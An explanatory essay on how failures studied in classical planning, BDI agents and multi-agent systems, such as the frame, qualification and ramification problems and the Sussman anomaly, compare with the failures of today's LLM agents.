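# What classical planning and multi-agent systems research anticipated about LLM agent failures

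## What did planning and multi-agent research study, and what is an LLM agent?

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. An LLM agent is such a model running in a loop. The model receives some text and outputs a request for an action, such as running a command or searching the web. It then receives the result before it outputs another request. Programmers now give whole software tasks to these agents.

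From the late 1960s to the 2000s, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) used explicit logic and hand-written rules to build programs that acted on their own, and they documented the programs' failures fairly thoroughly. The programs lost track of what an action had changed, kept following plans after events had made them obsolete, and broke down when they had to work in teams. People who use LLM agents now report failures that sound much the same. Judging whether they are the same requires knowing how the older programs worked.

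The older work came from three overlapping communities. Classical planning computes a sequence of actions before executing any of them. Research on belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents dealt with programs that must keep acting while the world changes. Multi-agent research put several such programs in one environment.

### Classical planning

A planning task has five parts, which *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) writes as Π = ⟨S, A, γ, s₀, G⟩. S is the set of possible world states, A is the set of actions, s₀ is the initial state, and G is the set of states in which the goal holds. The transition function γ takes a state and an action and returns the resulting state. If an action is impossible in a state, γ is undefined there and the action is not *applicable*.

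A plan is a finite sequence of actions a₁, …, a_T. Running it from the initial state s₀ gives s₁ = γ(s₀, a₁), then s₂ = γ(s₁, a₂), and so on. The plan is *executable* if each action is applicable in the state in which it is taken. It is *valid* if it is executable and the last state belongs to G.

Even a small warehouse has far too many states to write γ out in full. The shorthand that became standard comes from *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), a technical note on a problem-solving program for robot research at the Stanford Research Institute. STRIPS described an action by its name, a *precondition* that must hold beforehand, and two lists of effects. The *add list* contains the facts that the action makes true. The *delete list* contains the facts that it makes false or that may no longer hold. Every other fact carries over unchanged, which removes the need for a separate rule (a "frame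 axiom") for each thing an action leaves alone.

Their worked example has a robot at place a, an object B at place b and an object C at place c. The goal is to have B at place k and C anywhere except c. The program has two actions to work with, goto and push, and push looks like this, with ATR standing for "the robot is at":

- push(u, x, y): the robot pushes object u from x to y
- Precondition: AT(u, x) and ATR(x)
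- Delete list: AT(u, x), ATR(x)
- Add list: AT(u, y), ATR(y)

The action goto(x, y) needs ATR(x), deletes it, and adds ATR(y). Three steps reach the goal:

| Step | Deletes | Adds | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | ATR(a), AT(B,b), AT(C,c) |
| goto(a,c) | ATR(a) | ATR(c) | ATR(c), AT(B,b), AT(C,c) |
| push(C,c,b) | AT(C,c), ATR(c) | AT(C,b), ATR(b) | ATR(b), AT(B,b), AT(C,b) |
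| push(B,b,k) | AT(B,b), ATR(b) | AT(B,k), ATR(k) | ATR(k), AT(B,k), AT(C,b) |

STRIPS found this plan largely by working back from the goal. It compared the starting state with the goal, looked for an action whose add list would reduce the difference, and made that action's precondition a new subgoal. Moving C away from c required a push, which required the robot to be at c, which in turn required goto(a,c). STRIPS at first left open where C should end up, and chose b only when pushing B required the robot to be there.

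The example also shows two ways a plan can be invalid. Without the first step, the plan cannot be executed, because the robot tries to push C from c while it is still at a. The two-step plan goto(a,b), push(B,b,k) can be executed but does not reach the goal, because C never leaves c. A computer can detect either fault. Most planners today take their tasks in PDDL, a standard language that keeps the preconditions and the add and delete effects, and tools such as the validator VAL check the plans, as *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) explains.

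The program was still unfinished when the 1970 note appeared, and the conference paper, Fikes and Nilsson (1971), *STRIPS*, followed a year later. STRIPS planned for Shakey, SRI's wheeled robot, which is about as close to deployment as early planning came. Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge (1998), *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development*, a survey of all three traditions, reports that planners of this type did reasonably well on toy problems such as stacking blocks but failed to scale. In the 1980s David Chapman proved that planning from scratch is undecidable in many circumstances, meaning that no algorithm can always determine whether a plan exists. Even when a planner did find the best plan, it might be the best only for the conditions when the planner began computing, and of little use if the world had changed since.

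### BDI agents

*BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) uses air traffic control to argue that an agent in a changing world needs three separate stores of information. The first holds its *beliefs*. Wind reports come only from some aircraft, at certain places and times, so the program has to store what it has gathered. The second holds its *desires*, the objectives it has at a given time, which may not all be achievable together. The third holds its *intentions*, the courses of action it has chosen. The program keeps to an intention until something gives it reason to reconsider, and the rule for when to do so is its *commitment strategy*. Recomputing the choice after every change in the wind would waste time the program should spend acting, but if it never recomputed, it might follow a course that no longer works. The vocabulary comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of human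 planning, but in the program these are ordinary data structures, and a belief can be stored as a row in a database.

The agent then runs a loop, which different descriptions divide into slightly different steps. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) gives a modern version. For a program handling an arriving aircraft, it would go roughly as follows.

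1. Update beliefs. A new wind reading arrives, and a belief revision function reconciles it with the beliefs already in the store, so that the two do not contradict each other.
2. Generate options. From its beliefs and its current intentions, the program works out what it could now pursue. If the aircraft is running early for a 19:00 landing, it could slow down or fly a longer path.
3. Choose intentions. A filter throws out options that the beliefs show to be unrealistic and adopts one or more of the rest.
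4. Act. The program carries out the next step of an intention.

At the end of each cycle in Rao and Georgeff's own loop, the program drops goals that it has achieved or that have become impossible. Agiollo and Omicini point out that at step 3, the agent in most BDI systems picks a plan from a library that engineers wrote in advance, rather than computing one. This is fast but works only for situations the engineers foresaw.

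The tradition dates from the mid-1980s, when Georgeff and Amy Lansky built the Procedural Reasoning System, an early BDI program that engineers later applied to fault diagnosis on the space shuttle. Rao and Georgeff describe OASIS at length. It gave each arriving aircraft its own agent and had others for sequencing, wind and coordination, with up to seventy or eighty agents at a time. In 1995 it was on trial at Sydney airport, using live radar data in parallel with the existing arrangements.

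### Multi-agent systems

OASIS was a multi-agent system as well as a BDI one, and the two literatures share many authors. Researchers usually date the multi-agent field from a 1980 workshop at MIT on distributed AI. They studied groups of programs that each see only part of the problem, with no central controller and no shared clock. According to Jennings and colleagues, the field's questions included how agents should divide a task and combine the results, and what they should tell each other, in what language, and when. Researchers also asked how one agent can reason about another's plans or notice that their intentions conflict, and how a designer can prevent chaotic or oscillating group behaviour when each member's own choices look sensible. Some researchers assumed agents with a common goal. Others assumed self-interested agents, which might lie, and borrowed from economics to design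 rules under which honesty is in each agent's interest. The work had industrial uses early on. For example, ARCHON, a platform for building multi-agent systems, helped manage electricity transport in northern Spain. In *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, Botti (2025) objects to "agentic AI" as a new label for an old field, and dates the first standards for agent communication to 1996 and the field's main conference to 2002.

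### The LLM agent loop

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as LLMs "autonomously using tools in a loop". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Suppose a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The program around the model, which engineers call the harness, assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The prompt contains general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, the current directory and, last, the user's request. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, in this case a shell command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and sends the prompt back to the model. The loop can run for hundreds of calls, and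 it ends when the model returns a message and no tool call.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues follow the older textbooks in treating an agent as a function that maps its history to its next call to the environment. The history is ⟨o₀, x₁, o₁, …, x_t, o_t⟩, where each x is a call and each o is an observation. This formal definition covers both LLM agents and BDI agents, which differ in how they use the history to choose the next call.

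STRIPS stored the state as a list of current facts and edited it after every action. An LLM agent has the *context*, the text in the prompt, which is closer to a log. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one so that the server can reuse earlier computation. When the working directory changes, Codex leaves the old entry in place and appends a message with the new one. In STRIPS terms, the update has an add list but no delete list, so the model has to work out at each step which of two conflicting entries still holds.

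The log also has a maximum length. When it grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a step known as *compaction*. Anthropic's engineers warn that compaction can discard details that only later turn out to matter. They also report that models recall facts less accurately as the context grows, an effect known as *context rot*.

An LLM agent also has a second store of information, the general knowledge in the model's trained weights. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) point out in *Contemporary Agent Technology* that an LLM has no proper "tell" operation, the command that let users of older knowledge-based systems add a fact permanently. If a user states that Google has a new chief executive, the statement affects the model's answers only while it remains in the context, and the weights do not change. The basic LLM loop has no counterpart to the belief revision function that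 BDI agents used to resolve conflicts between new information and existing beliefs.

Goals in an LLM agent are also text. STRIPS had a goal formula and BDI agents had stores of desires and intentions, but an LLM agent's goal is a passage in the user's message, followed by perhaps a hundred pages of tool output. Plans, if there are any, are text that the model writes. Codex gives the model a tool called update_plan for this, and Anthropic describes agents that keep to-do lists and notes in files outside the context. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) matches beliefs to memory, desires to goals and constraints, and intentions to active plans and tool calls. This mapping is useful but can mislead, because the BDI interpreter's code made it go through its intentions on every cycle, while a to-do list affects an LLM agent only if the model reads it and acts on it. The paper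 argues that the surrounding architecture should adopt, monitor and revise plans by explicit rules and leave only the drafting to the model.

A classical planner can be *sound*, meaning it returns only valid plans, and *complete*, meaning it finds a plan whenever one exists. LLM planning guarantees neither, as *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) acknowledges, although its title suggests that a method without guarantees can still perform well. The classical guarantees apply only to the description of the world that the planner received, so a valid plan can fail at its first step if that description is wrong. Rao and Georgeff held that one could verify a BDI agent's behaviour in advance if one knew how its environment changes. Their full design required procedures that no computer can carry out, and the version that ran was a simplification.

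Even so, the older programs had a definite test of whether they had reached the goal. STRIPS stopped when a theorem prover had shown that the goal held in its model of the world. Codex ends its turn when the model produces a message such as "I added the diagram", and the loop itself doesn't check that the diagram exists. Developers can add such checks, and Nowaczyk's design places several between the model and its tools.

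In exchange, an LLM agent can handle a wider range of tasks. It can edit a README, for example, without anyone first writing a precondition formula for that action. Older systems had only the knowledge that people entered by hand, and Bădică and colleagues describe how slow that work was and how abruptly the systems failed on anything that knowledge didn't cover.

### What counts as the same failure

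Earlier research on planning and multi-agent systems describes so many kinds of failure that almost any failure of an LLM agent will resemble one of them. To show that this research anticipated a particular failure, we therefore have to compare causes as well as symptoms.

An old failure *recurs* if the same mechanism produces it in LLM agents. Suppose a robot's plan fails at a locked door because the planner's description of the door omits the lock, and an LLM agent's plan fails at a database login because the tool's description omits the login. A *shared symptom* with a different cause is weaker evidence of anticipation. For example, an old booking program might buy a ticket for a cancelled trip because its code never rechecks a goal, while an LLM agent might buy one because compaction dropped the cancellation notice. Other old failures show *no return* in LLM agents. An old household robot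 might halt at "tidy up a bit" because nobody wrote a rule for the phrase, while an LLM agent would start tidying. These cases count against the claim of anticipation, so a tally that omits them will overstate how much the older research anticipated.

The first verdict is the hardest to establish. In STRIPS, anyone could find the cause of a failure by reading the add and delete lists. An LLM has no such lists, so researchers have to test a suspected cause by changing it and checking whether the failure goes away. For the cancelled trip, that would mean putting the notice back into the context and running the agent again.

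## What is the frame problem, and do LLM agents have it?

The frame problem arose in 1969, when John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were working out how to describe actions in logic so that a program could reason about them. They tried to prove that one person could reach another by telephone, and had to add the assumption that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. People take this for granted, but the proof had to include it, and a longer chain of actions would need a great many similar assumptions. Philosophers later used the name for the much broader question of how any thinker manages to consider only what matters.

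Symbolic AI more or less solved the technical problem of representing what an action changes and what it leaves unchanged, but made little headway on the broader problem of deciding which facts are relevant. LLM agents seem to be better at judging relevance than at keeping track of what has changed.

### Frame axioms and how many a program needs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of a red object in a house. Under one rule, painting an object a colour gives it that colour. Under another, moving an object to a place puts it there. Someone paints the object blue and then moves it to the garden. Logically, these rules imply only that the object is now in the garden. We can't conclude that it is still blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. To get the obvious answer, we have to add that moving an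 object doesn't change its colour and that painting it doesn't change its position. These additions are called *frame axioms*.

Almost every pairing of an action with a fact needs a frame axiom, because most actions leave most facts unchanged. A program with 20 actions and 100 facts can therefore need up to 20 × 100 = 2,000 frame axioms. Brachman and Levesque's lecture slides *Actions* (2005) put the figure at about twice that, because true facts that stay true and false facts that stay false need separate axioms. Someone has to think of all these axioms, and the program has to reason with them. In one example from the slides, electing a new Prime Minister of Canada does not change an object's colour, and strictly speaking the program needs an axiom for that too.

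In his 1984 essay *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett says an early version of the robot Shakey could work through every frame axiom by brute force because its world was so bare. STRIPS needed only 20 descriptions for 20 actions, since it assumed that an action changes nothing except what its description lists.

This worked well in practice, but it was a rule about how the program updated its records, and logicians wanted to know what justified it. In a February 1985 note, *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* (JMC, 1985), McCarthy complained that programs like STRIPS can draw false conclusions from true premises, and that they work, when they do, because someone has debugged the particular collection of facts they run on. If someone adds another true fact, a program that had drawn only true conclusions may start drawing false ones.

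### The Yale shooting problem

The obvious fix is a general rule that things stay as they are unless something changes them. Ordinary logic can't accommodate such a rule, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion, and the rule has exceptions that no one can list in advance. For example, moving an object usually doesn't change its colour, but moving it into a pot of paint does. By the early 1980s, several researchers had built *nonmonotonic* logics, in which a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion. In McCarthy's version, *circumscription*, one writes that facts normally persist and then assumes only the exceptions that the premises require. In a 1985 note, McCarthy agreed with Drew McDermott, a researcher at Yale, that nonmonotonic reasoning had essentially solved the frame problem.

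A year later McDermott helped to show that it hadn't. In *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, Hanks and McDermott (1986) tried the method on a story, written as four axioms, in which someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots a person.

1. The person is alive at the start.
2. After a loading event, the gun is loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded, shooting makes the person dead, and the shooting counts as abnormal for the fact "alive".
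4. A fact that holds before an event still holds after it, unless the event is abnormal for that fact.

No axiom makes waiting abnormal for anything, so the gun should stay loaded and the person should die. You reach that answer by working forward in time and assuming at each event that everything is normal unless an axiom requires an abnormality. Loading is normal for "alive" and waiting is normal for "loaded", so the gun is still loaded when it is fired, and axiom 3 then forces a single abnormality.

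We can also work backward from the shot. If the shooting was normal for "alive", the person survives, so by axiom 3 the gun cannot have been loaded at the moment of the shot. But it was loaded just after the loading, so it must have become unloaded during the wait, and by axiom 4 the waiting was abnormal for "loaded". This story also has a single abnormality.

| | Intended story | Unwanted story |
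|---|---|---|
| After loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| After shooting | dead | alive |
| The one abnormality | shooting ends "alive" | waiting ends "loaded" |

Circumscription rules out a story only if another story's abnormalities are a proper subset of its own. These two stories each have one abnormality, and the abnormalities differ, so neither story is ruled out. The axioms therefore imply only what is true in both, which for the moment after the shot is little more than "dead or alive". Hanks and McDermott got the same result in two rival logics, one of them McDermott's own.

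One fix, proposed by Yoav Shoham, was to prefer stories in which abnormal events happen as late as possible. This gives the right answer for the gun, but a doubtful one if the wait lasts several years, since by then one might well expect the gun to be unloaded. Hanks and McDermott also objected more generally that if a researcher has to add a special principle to get the right answer, the reasoning is in that principle and the logic is only a notation for it. A revised version of their paper appeared in a journal as *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection* (1987).

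### Reiter's successor-state axioms

Raymond Reiter's solution stays within ordinary logic. Reiter (1991), in *The Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, billed it in the subtitle as "A Simple Solution (Sometimes)". The trick is to organise the rules by fact instead of by action. For each fact F, list the conditions under which an action makes F true, and the conditions under which an action makes it false. Then assume that both lists are complete. One axiom per fact now does all the work, and in Brachman and Levesque's notation it reads:

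F(do(a, s)) ≡ P(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬N(a, s))

Here do(a, s) is the situation after action a in situation s, P is the list for making F true, and N is the list for making F false. F holds after an action if the action made it true, or if it already held and the action did not make it false. In their example, an object is broken after an action if the object is fragile and the action was dropping it, if the action was a bomb exploding next to it, or if it was already broken and the action was not repairing it.

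Under this rule, the gun is loaded after an action if the action loaded it, or if it was already loaded and the action did not unload it. Waiting neither loads nor unloads the gun, so a loaded gun stays loaded and the unwanted story cannot arise.

A program with 100 facts and 20 actions needs 100 of these *successor-state axioms* and 20 precondition axioms, so 120 in total instead of thousands. It also needs some axioms stating that actions with different names are different actions. The length of each successor-state axiom grows only with the number of actions that affect its fact.

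The "sometimes" is needed because the lists must be complete, only a few actions may affect any one fact, and every action must have a definite outcome. *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* (Thielscher, 1999) adds that the axioms solve only the *representational* problem of writing the non-changes down briefly. They leave the *inferential* problem of computing what holds now without also working through everything that stayed the same. Most working programs handled this with what McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy of changing the records that the action affects and ignoring the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards the technical problem, with those additions, as "more-or-less solved".

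### Unlisted preconditions and indirect effects

Reiter's lists depend on the person who writes them, who may leave out conditions an action needs in order to work (the qualification problem) or the action's indirect effects (the ramification problem).

The *qualification problem* is that no one can list everything an action requires. McCarthy and Hayes noticed it in the same telephone example. If you look up a person's number and dial it, you will reach them unless the page is missing from the directory, someone has inked out the number, the telephone company printed it wrongly, or the system is down. You can always add another condition. Dennett retells a later illustration of McCarthy's, in which someone is given the puzzle of getting missionaries and cannibals across a river with one small boat and suggests using a bridge. When told there is no bridge, this person suggests a helicopter,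 and then objects to the official solution because the boat might leak.

Reiter's scheme stipulates that the list of preconditions is complete. In Brachman and Levesque's version, a robot can pick up an object exactly when it is holding nothing, the object is not too heavy, and the robot is next to it. A glass glued to the shelf can meet all three conditions even though the robot can't pick it up.

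The *ramification problem* concerns the indirect effects of actions. Dennett imagines planning a midnight snack by the STRIPS assumption. The plan includes carrying a plate of turkey to the table, but the description of "carry" mentions only the plate, so in the program's model the turkey stays in the kitchen. A programmer can patch the definition, but doing so causes new problems elsewhere. Lespérance, Levesque and Reiter, in *A Situation Calculus Approach to Modeling and Programming Agents*, set indirect effects aside in their main treatment and point to an extension that compiles them into the successor-state axioms. With that extension, the model moves the turkey with the plate, provided that someone has written down that things on a plate move with it.

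### Dennett's robots and Fodor's argument

Dennett thought these technical puzzles were a symptom of something deeper, and he argued this with three imaginary robots. Each robot's spare battery is in a room with a time bomb, and the battery and the bomb are on the same wagon.

The robot R1 saves the battery by pulling the wagon out of the room, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 had that information but didn't infer that pulling out the wagon would also bring out the bomb. The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the consequences of an action before taking it. The bomb explodes just after R1D1 has proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. Their next model, R2D1, can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room, listing thousands of irrelevant consequences to ignore, until the bomb goes off.

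R2D1 fails because it examines each consequence before dismissing it. A useful robot has to ignore most of what it knows without examining it, while still considering what matters. More accurate information doesn't solve this problem. Dennett supposes that R1D1 knows the exact probability of every effect of its actions, including a probability of 0.997 that the bomb stays on the wagon. R1D1 would still have to find that entry in an enormous table in time to use it.

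The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that there could be no general recipe for finding what is relevant. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the argument, anything a thinker knows might turn out to bear on anything else, and what does bear on it depends on context. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, the relevant result is that it can now fill the cup, unless its job is to clean the cupboard, in which case the patch of shelf where the cup stood is relevant. Rules could specify what is relevant in each context, but the robot could recognise the context only by picking out its relevant features, which raises the same problem again. Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". A search engine can quickly find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but someone first has to think of searching for those two words.

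Fodor also attacked the assumption that most facts stay the same. He defined a particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is on, so switching off the fridge changes a fact about every particle in the universe. The assumption is true only if someone has already chosen sensible facts to count, and the logic doesn't determine which facts those are.

Many AI researchers replied that this was not their problem. In his note, McCarthy proposed keeping the name "frame problem" for the narrow difficulty and finding another for the general one, and he liked McDermott's suggestion, "the prediction problem". The philosopher Lormand, in the encyclopedia entry *Frame Problem* (1998), calls the philosophical versions "merely superficially related" to the original. Dennett had anticipated this response, writing that if solving the narrow problem just moves the difficulty to another part of the system,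 the name might as well move with it.

McCarthy has the stronger case on the history, because the 1969 problem was about writing axioms and Reiter's solution does not depend on any theory of relevance. But the technical solutions avoided Fodor's objection only because a person had chosen the facts and actions beforehand. An agent meant to handle any task a user types in needs another way to choose them.

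### Do LLM agents know what is relevant?

Training determines which facts an LLM considers and which it ignores. Dennett described an "installation problem": a snack-making robot needs to know that mayonnaise doesn't dissolve knives, along with trillions of similarly mundane facts, stored so that it can retrieve the relevant ones when needed. He doubted that anyone could write them down one by one. LLMs have learned a large share of them from text, without anyone listing them. An agent asked to add a diagram to a README file doesn't first work through irrelevant facts, such as that the edit won't change the colour of the walls.

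*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, 2025) tries to measure this directly, using a single written scenario in which the model acts as a city guide. The prompt lists ten things going on in the city, including a broken-down car, an apartment building that could collapse at any moment, delayed trains and mimosa flowers in bloom. A user wants to go to the library, and the model has to say which items affect the route, which it can ignore, and what route it suggests. The prompt then adds that the path near the café is closed and that the user wants to take a train to a museum afterwards, and the model has to revise the route.

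Oka ran twelve models, one of them in two versions, five times each without worked examples. Each answer could earn up to ten points on six criteria, such as selecting relevant information and adapting to the update.

| Model | Mean score out of 60 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 53.6 |
| GPT-4o | 47.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0 |
| Phi-3 mini | 28.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 27.8 |
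| Phi-3 mini, compressed to 8 bits | 19.0 |

The other six, all small open models, scored 10 or less. Oka concludes that some commercial models are beginning to give substantial answers to the problem, at least under limited conditions.

I would put little weight on the exact numbers.

GPT-4o was the only grader, including for its own answers, and no human checked its scores. It gave the two versions of Phi-3 mini 28 and 19 points for answers that Oka describes as identical on the surface. That nine-point difference is larger than the gap between any two adjacent scores in the top four. The study used one scenario and no answer key, and all the models are now well out of date.

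The design also makes the task easier for the models. The prompt lists ten candidate facts, and the model has to pick the ones that matter, whereas R1D1 had to find one fact among everything it knew. So the benchmark shows that the better models of early 2025 could sensibly judge which facts on a short list were relevant. Everyday use is stronger evidence about the harder version, since agents routinely complete software tasks for which no one has listed the relevant facts.

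This does not quite refute Fodor, because his argument was aimed at programs that reason over stored sentences, and an LLM's weights are not a list of sentences. Some philosophers think the problem also arises for neural networks, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and nobody can yet explain in any detail how a trained model picks out what is relevant. As a prediction about what machines could do, though, the pessimistic reading has held up poorly, since LLM agents do not show the paralysis of R1D1 and R2D1.

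LLM agents may well still miss an occasional relevant fact in unusual circumstances, as R1 did, for a reason similar to the one that limited some older programs. Dennett discussed a proposal to give programs a stock of stereotyped situations, each with its own defaults about what to notice. Such programs did well when the world matched the stereotype and badly when it didn't. An LLM has vastly more to draw on, but its defaults also come from usual situations, which rarely include a bomb on a wagon.

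### Do LLM agents keep track of what is true now?

The technical problem looks quite different in an LLM agent, which has no axioms and therefore no missing frame axioms. The agent also has no successor-state axiom to guarantee that it will still treat a fact from step 3 as true at step 60 if nothing has changed it, and stop doing so if something has.

Suppose an agent lists the files in a folder at step 3, moves one of them at step 12, and needs it again at step 60. As with Codex's working directory, the context holds both the old entry and the update, and a model that relies on the old listing will look in the wrong place. If compaction has removed the record of the move, the model can't know where the file is without checking again. In the logic of 1969, a fact carried over only if someone wrote an axiom for it. An LLM agent's context keeps outdated facts as text by default, and compaction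 can remove the current ones.

*Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) traces several failures of LLM agents to this lack of an explicit state. It focuses on facts that the agent can't observe directly. One of its two test cases is a textbook exercise in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors and the agent can listen before opening one. Suppose listening points to the correct door 85% of the time and the agent starts at 50–50. After one growl from the left, the probability that the tiger is on the left is 85%. A second growl from the left raises it to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 97%. If the second growl comes from the right instead, the probability returns to 50%.

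The agent needs to remember only that probability. "Left, then right" and "right, then left" both lead to 50–50, so they should lead to the same choice. But an LLM agent reads the transcript, and it may choose differently because the two transcripts are different texts. It may also choose differently when two transcripts differ only in formatting or in how much the model has written to itself along the way. McCarthy complained that adding a truth could spoil the conclusions of STRIPS-like programs. LLM agents have a similar problem, though its cause is new.

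Chattopadhayay and Halder's remedy is to move the record-keeping from the LLM to a separate program, the Belief-State Engine, which keeps a probability for every possible hidden state. To update the probabilities, the engine first works out what the latest action would have done to each possible state, then reweights the states by how well each fits the new observation. The LLM sees only the resulting probabilities, not the transcript. On the tiger exercise and a simulated network attack, they report higher returns, better calibrated beliefs and more consistent decisions with the engine.

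Someone has to give the engine a model of how each action changes each state, including what the action leaves unchanged. The engineer therefore has to solve the frame problem again, along with Fodor's version of it, since the engineer also decides which states exist. Even an earlier version of the paper had an error here. Its algorithm left out the step that applies the action, which gives wrong answers whenever an action changes the hidden state. The tiger exercise would not expose this error when the agent listens at a door, because listening doesn't change the state.

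In *Model-First Reasoning LLM Agents*, Kumar and Rana (2025) have the LLM do the engineer's work. Before planning, the model must list the problem's entities, the properties that can change, the actions with their preconditions and effects, and the constraints. It must then plan using only that list, which is close to having it write its own STRIPS description. On tasks such as scheduling medication, Kumar and Rana rate constraint violations as low with this method, medium with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and medium to low when the model alternates reasoning with actions. These ratings are their own impressions of examples they selected, so the study supports the idea only weakly.

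Neither experiment tests the moved-file case. The agent never saw the fact about the tiger, while the frame problem concerns facts that the agent did see but that may no longer hold. Kumar and Rana judge finished plans, which can go wrong for many reasons besides a lost fact. A direct test would give an agent a long task, change one fact early on, and vary only the amount of text between the change and the point where the fact matters.

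On present evidence, LLM agents share the frame problem's symptom but not its cause. Like classical planners, they can act on a wrong picture of the current state. But Reiter's axioms address a gap in a planner's rules, whereas an LLM agent has to reconstruct the current state from a log. The older remedy still partly applies, because a program outside the model can store the current state and update it. If the state is something like a folder or a database, the computer already stores it and the agent can check it directly.

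Checking the environment matters even more when others can change it. Lespérance and colleagues considered an agent that may not know when other agents act. To be safe, it has to discard, at every step, whatever it knew about facts the others could have changed. The researchers admit that this would usually leave it knowing too little. Their example, a group of meeting-scheduling programs, avoided this problem because only one program could edit each person's calendar. An LLM agent that shares a code repository with people and other agents seldom has that protection, so information in its context can become outdated even when the agent itself has changed nothing.

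### Do unlisted preconditions and indirect effects still cause trouble?

Everyday cases of both problems have largely gone away. A model trained on ordinary text doesn't need a rule to work out that the turkey moves with the plate, or that a call won't go through if the telephone system is down. It can also take a puzzle as intended, unlike McCarthy's inventive dunce.

The remaining cases are specific to the environment where the agent works. One is the database login missing from a tool's description. Another is a company's payroll script that depends on the name of a column the agent is about to change. General knowledge may lead the agent to suspect such problems, but it isn't enough to establish that this script reads this column. In both cases, as in classical planning, somebody's description of an action leaves out a condition or a consequence. The qualification and ramification problems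 therefore recur in LLM agents, but over a much smaller range of cases than before.

These problems can easily return in full under Kumar and Rana's method. A model told to plan using only the preconditions and effects it has listed can't use anything else it knows, so a glass glued to the shelf is a problem again. Kumar and Rana acknowledge that mistakes in the list carry directly over into the plan. An agent without that restriction can at least notice that the glass won't move and reconsider, if it checks the result of its action.

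## Can LLM agents produce valid plans?

A program with an accurate list of what every action requires and changes still has to find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. For decades researchers treated this search as the hard part of planning, and between 2022 and 2024 several studies concluded that LLMs couldn't do it. By 2026 the best models were solving about as many competition tasks as the best classical planners.

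### The Sussman anomaly

A planner can't always split a goal into parts and achieve them one at a time, though planning would be much easier if it could. A three-block puzzle that Gerald Sussman described in the early 1970s shows why. Blocks A and B are on a table, and block C is on top of A. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. The planner can move only one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it.

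| Order of work | Moves | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A on B first | C to the table, A onto B | B can't go onto C until A comes off again |
| B on C first | B onto C | A is under both other blocks, so B has to come off again |
| Interleaved | C to the table, B onto C, A onto B | Both parts of the goal hold |

Each move's delete list removes a fact that the other subgoal needs. Moving A onto B deletes the fact that B is clear, which is a precondition for moving B. Moving B onto C deletes the fact that C is clear, which is a precondition for lifting C off A. A planner that finishes one subgoal before starting the other therefore has to undo its own work. The short plan takes one step towards "A on B", switches to "B on C", and then returns to "A on B".

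Sussman's 1973 thesis, *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition*, presented HACKER, a program that kept a library of procedures for known types of problem and wrote a new one when none applied. Around 1975, according to *Blocks World*, a set of lecture notes from Cardiff University, researchers turned to planners such as NOAH, which could work on several subgoals together. Working on subgoals together deals with the Sussman anomaly, but it gives the planner many more orderings to consider.

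### How hard is planning in general?

Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether a STRIPS task with a finite list of facts and actions has a plan is *PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory (a polynomial in the size of the input), however long that takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of these, and researchers assume that no algorithm solves all of them quickly, though nobody has proved it.

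A task with 100 true-or-false facts shows why moderate memory is enough. Such a task has at most 2¹⁰⁰ states. If a plan visits the same state twice, removing the steps between the visits leaves a shorter plan that still works, so the shortest plan has fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ steps. A program can search for such a plan without storing it. It tries a possible halfway state, checks whether each half of the plan is feasible, and splits each half again in the same way. After about 100 splits, each remaining check is whether one action links two given states. The program needs to remember only about 100 states at a time, although it may have to run for an extremely long time.

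Bylander also showed how to write any computation with limited memory as a set of STRIPS actions, so that a plan exists exactly when the computation accepts its input. A fast general planner could therefore solve every problem in PSPACE quickly, even if it only handled actions with at most two preconditions and two effects. Planning is still NP-hard when actions have one precondition and one effect, but *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS₁¹* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) reports that the exact complexity of this case is unknown.

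The theorem applies to every planner, so no LLM will solve all STRIPS tasks quickly either. But it concerns the worst case, and typical tasks can be far easier. In block-stacking tasks, a planner can always find a plan easily by putting every block on the table and then building the required towers from the bottom up. This method even gives the shortest plan for Sussman's puzzle, although finding the shortest plan for an arbitrary set of blocks is NP-hard.

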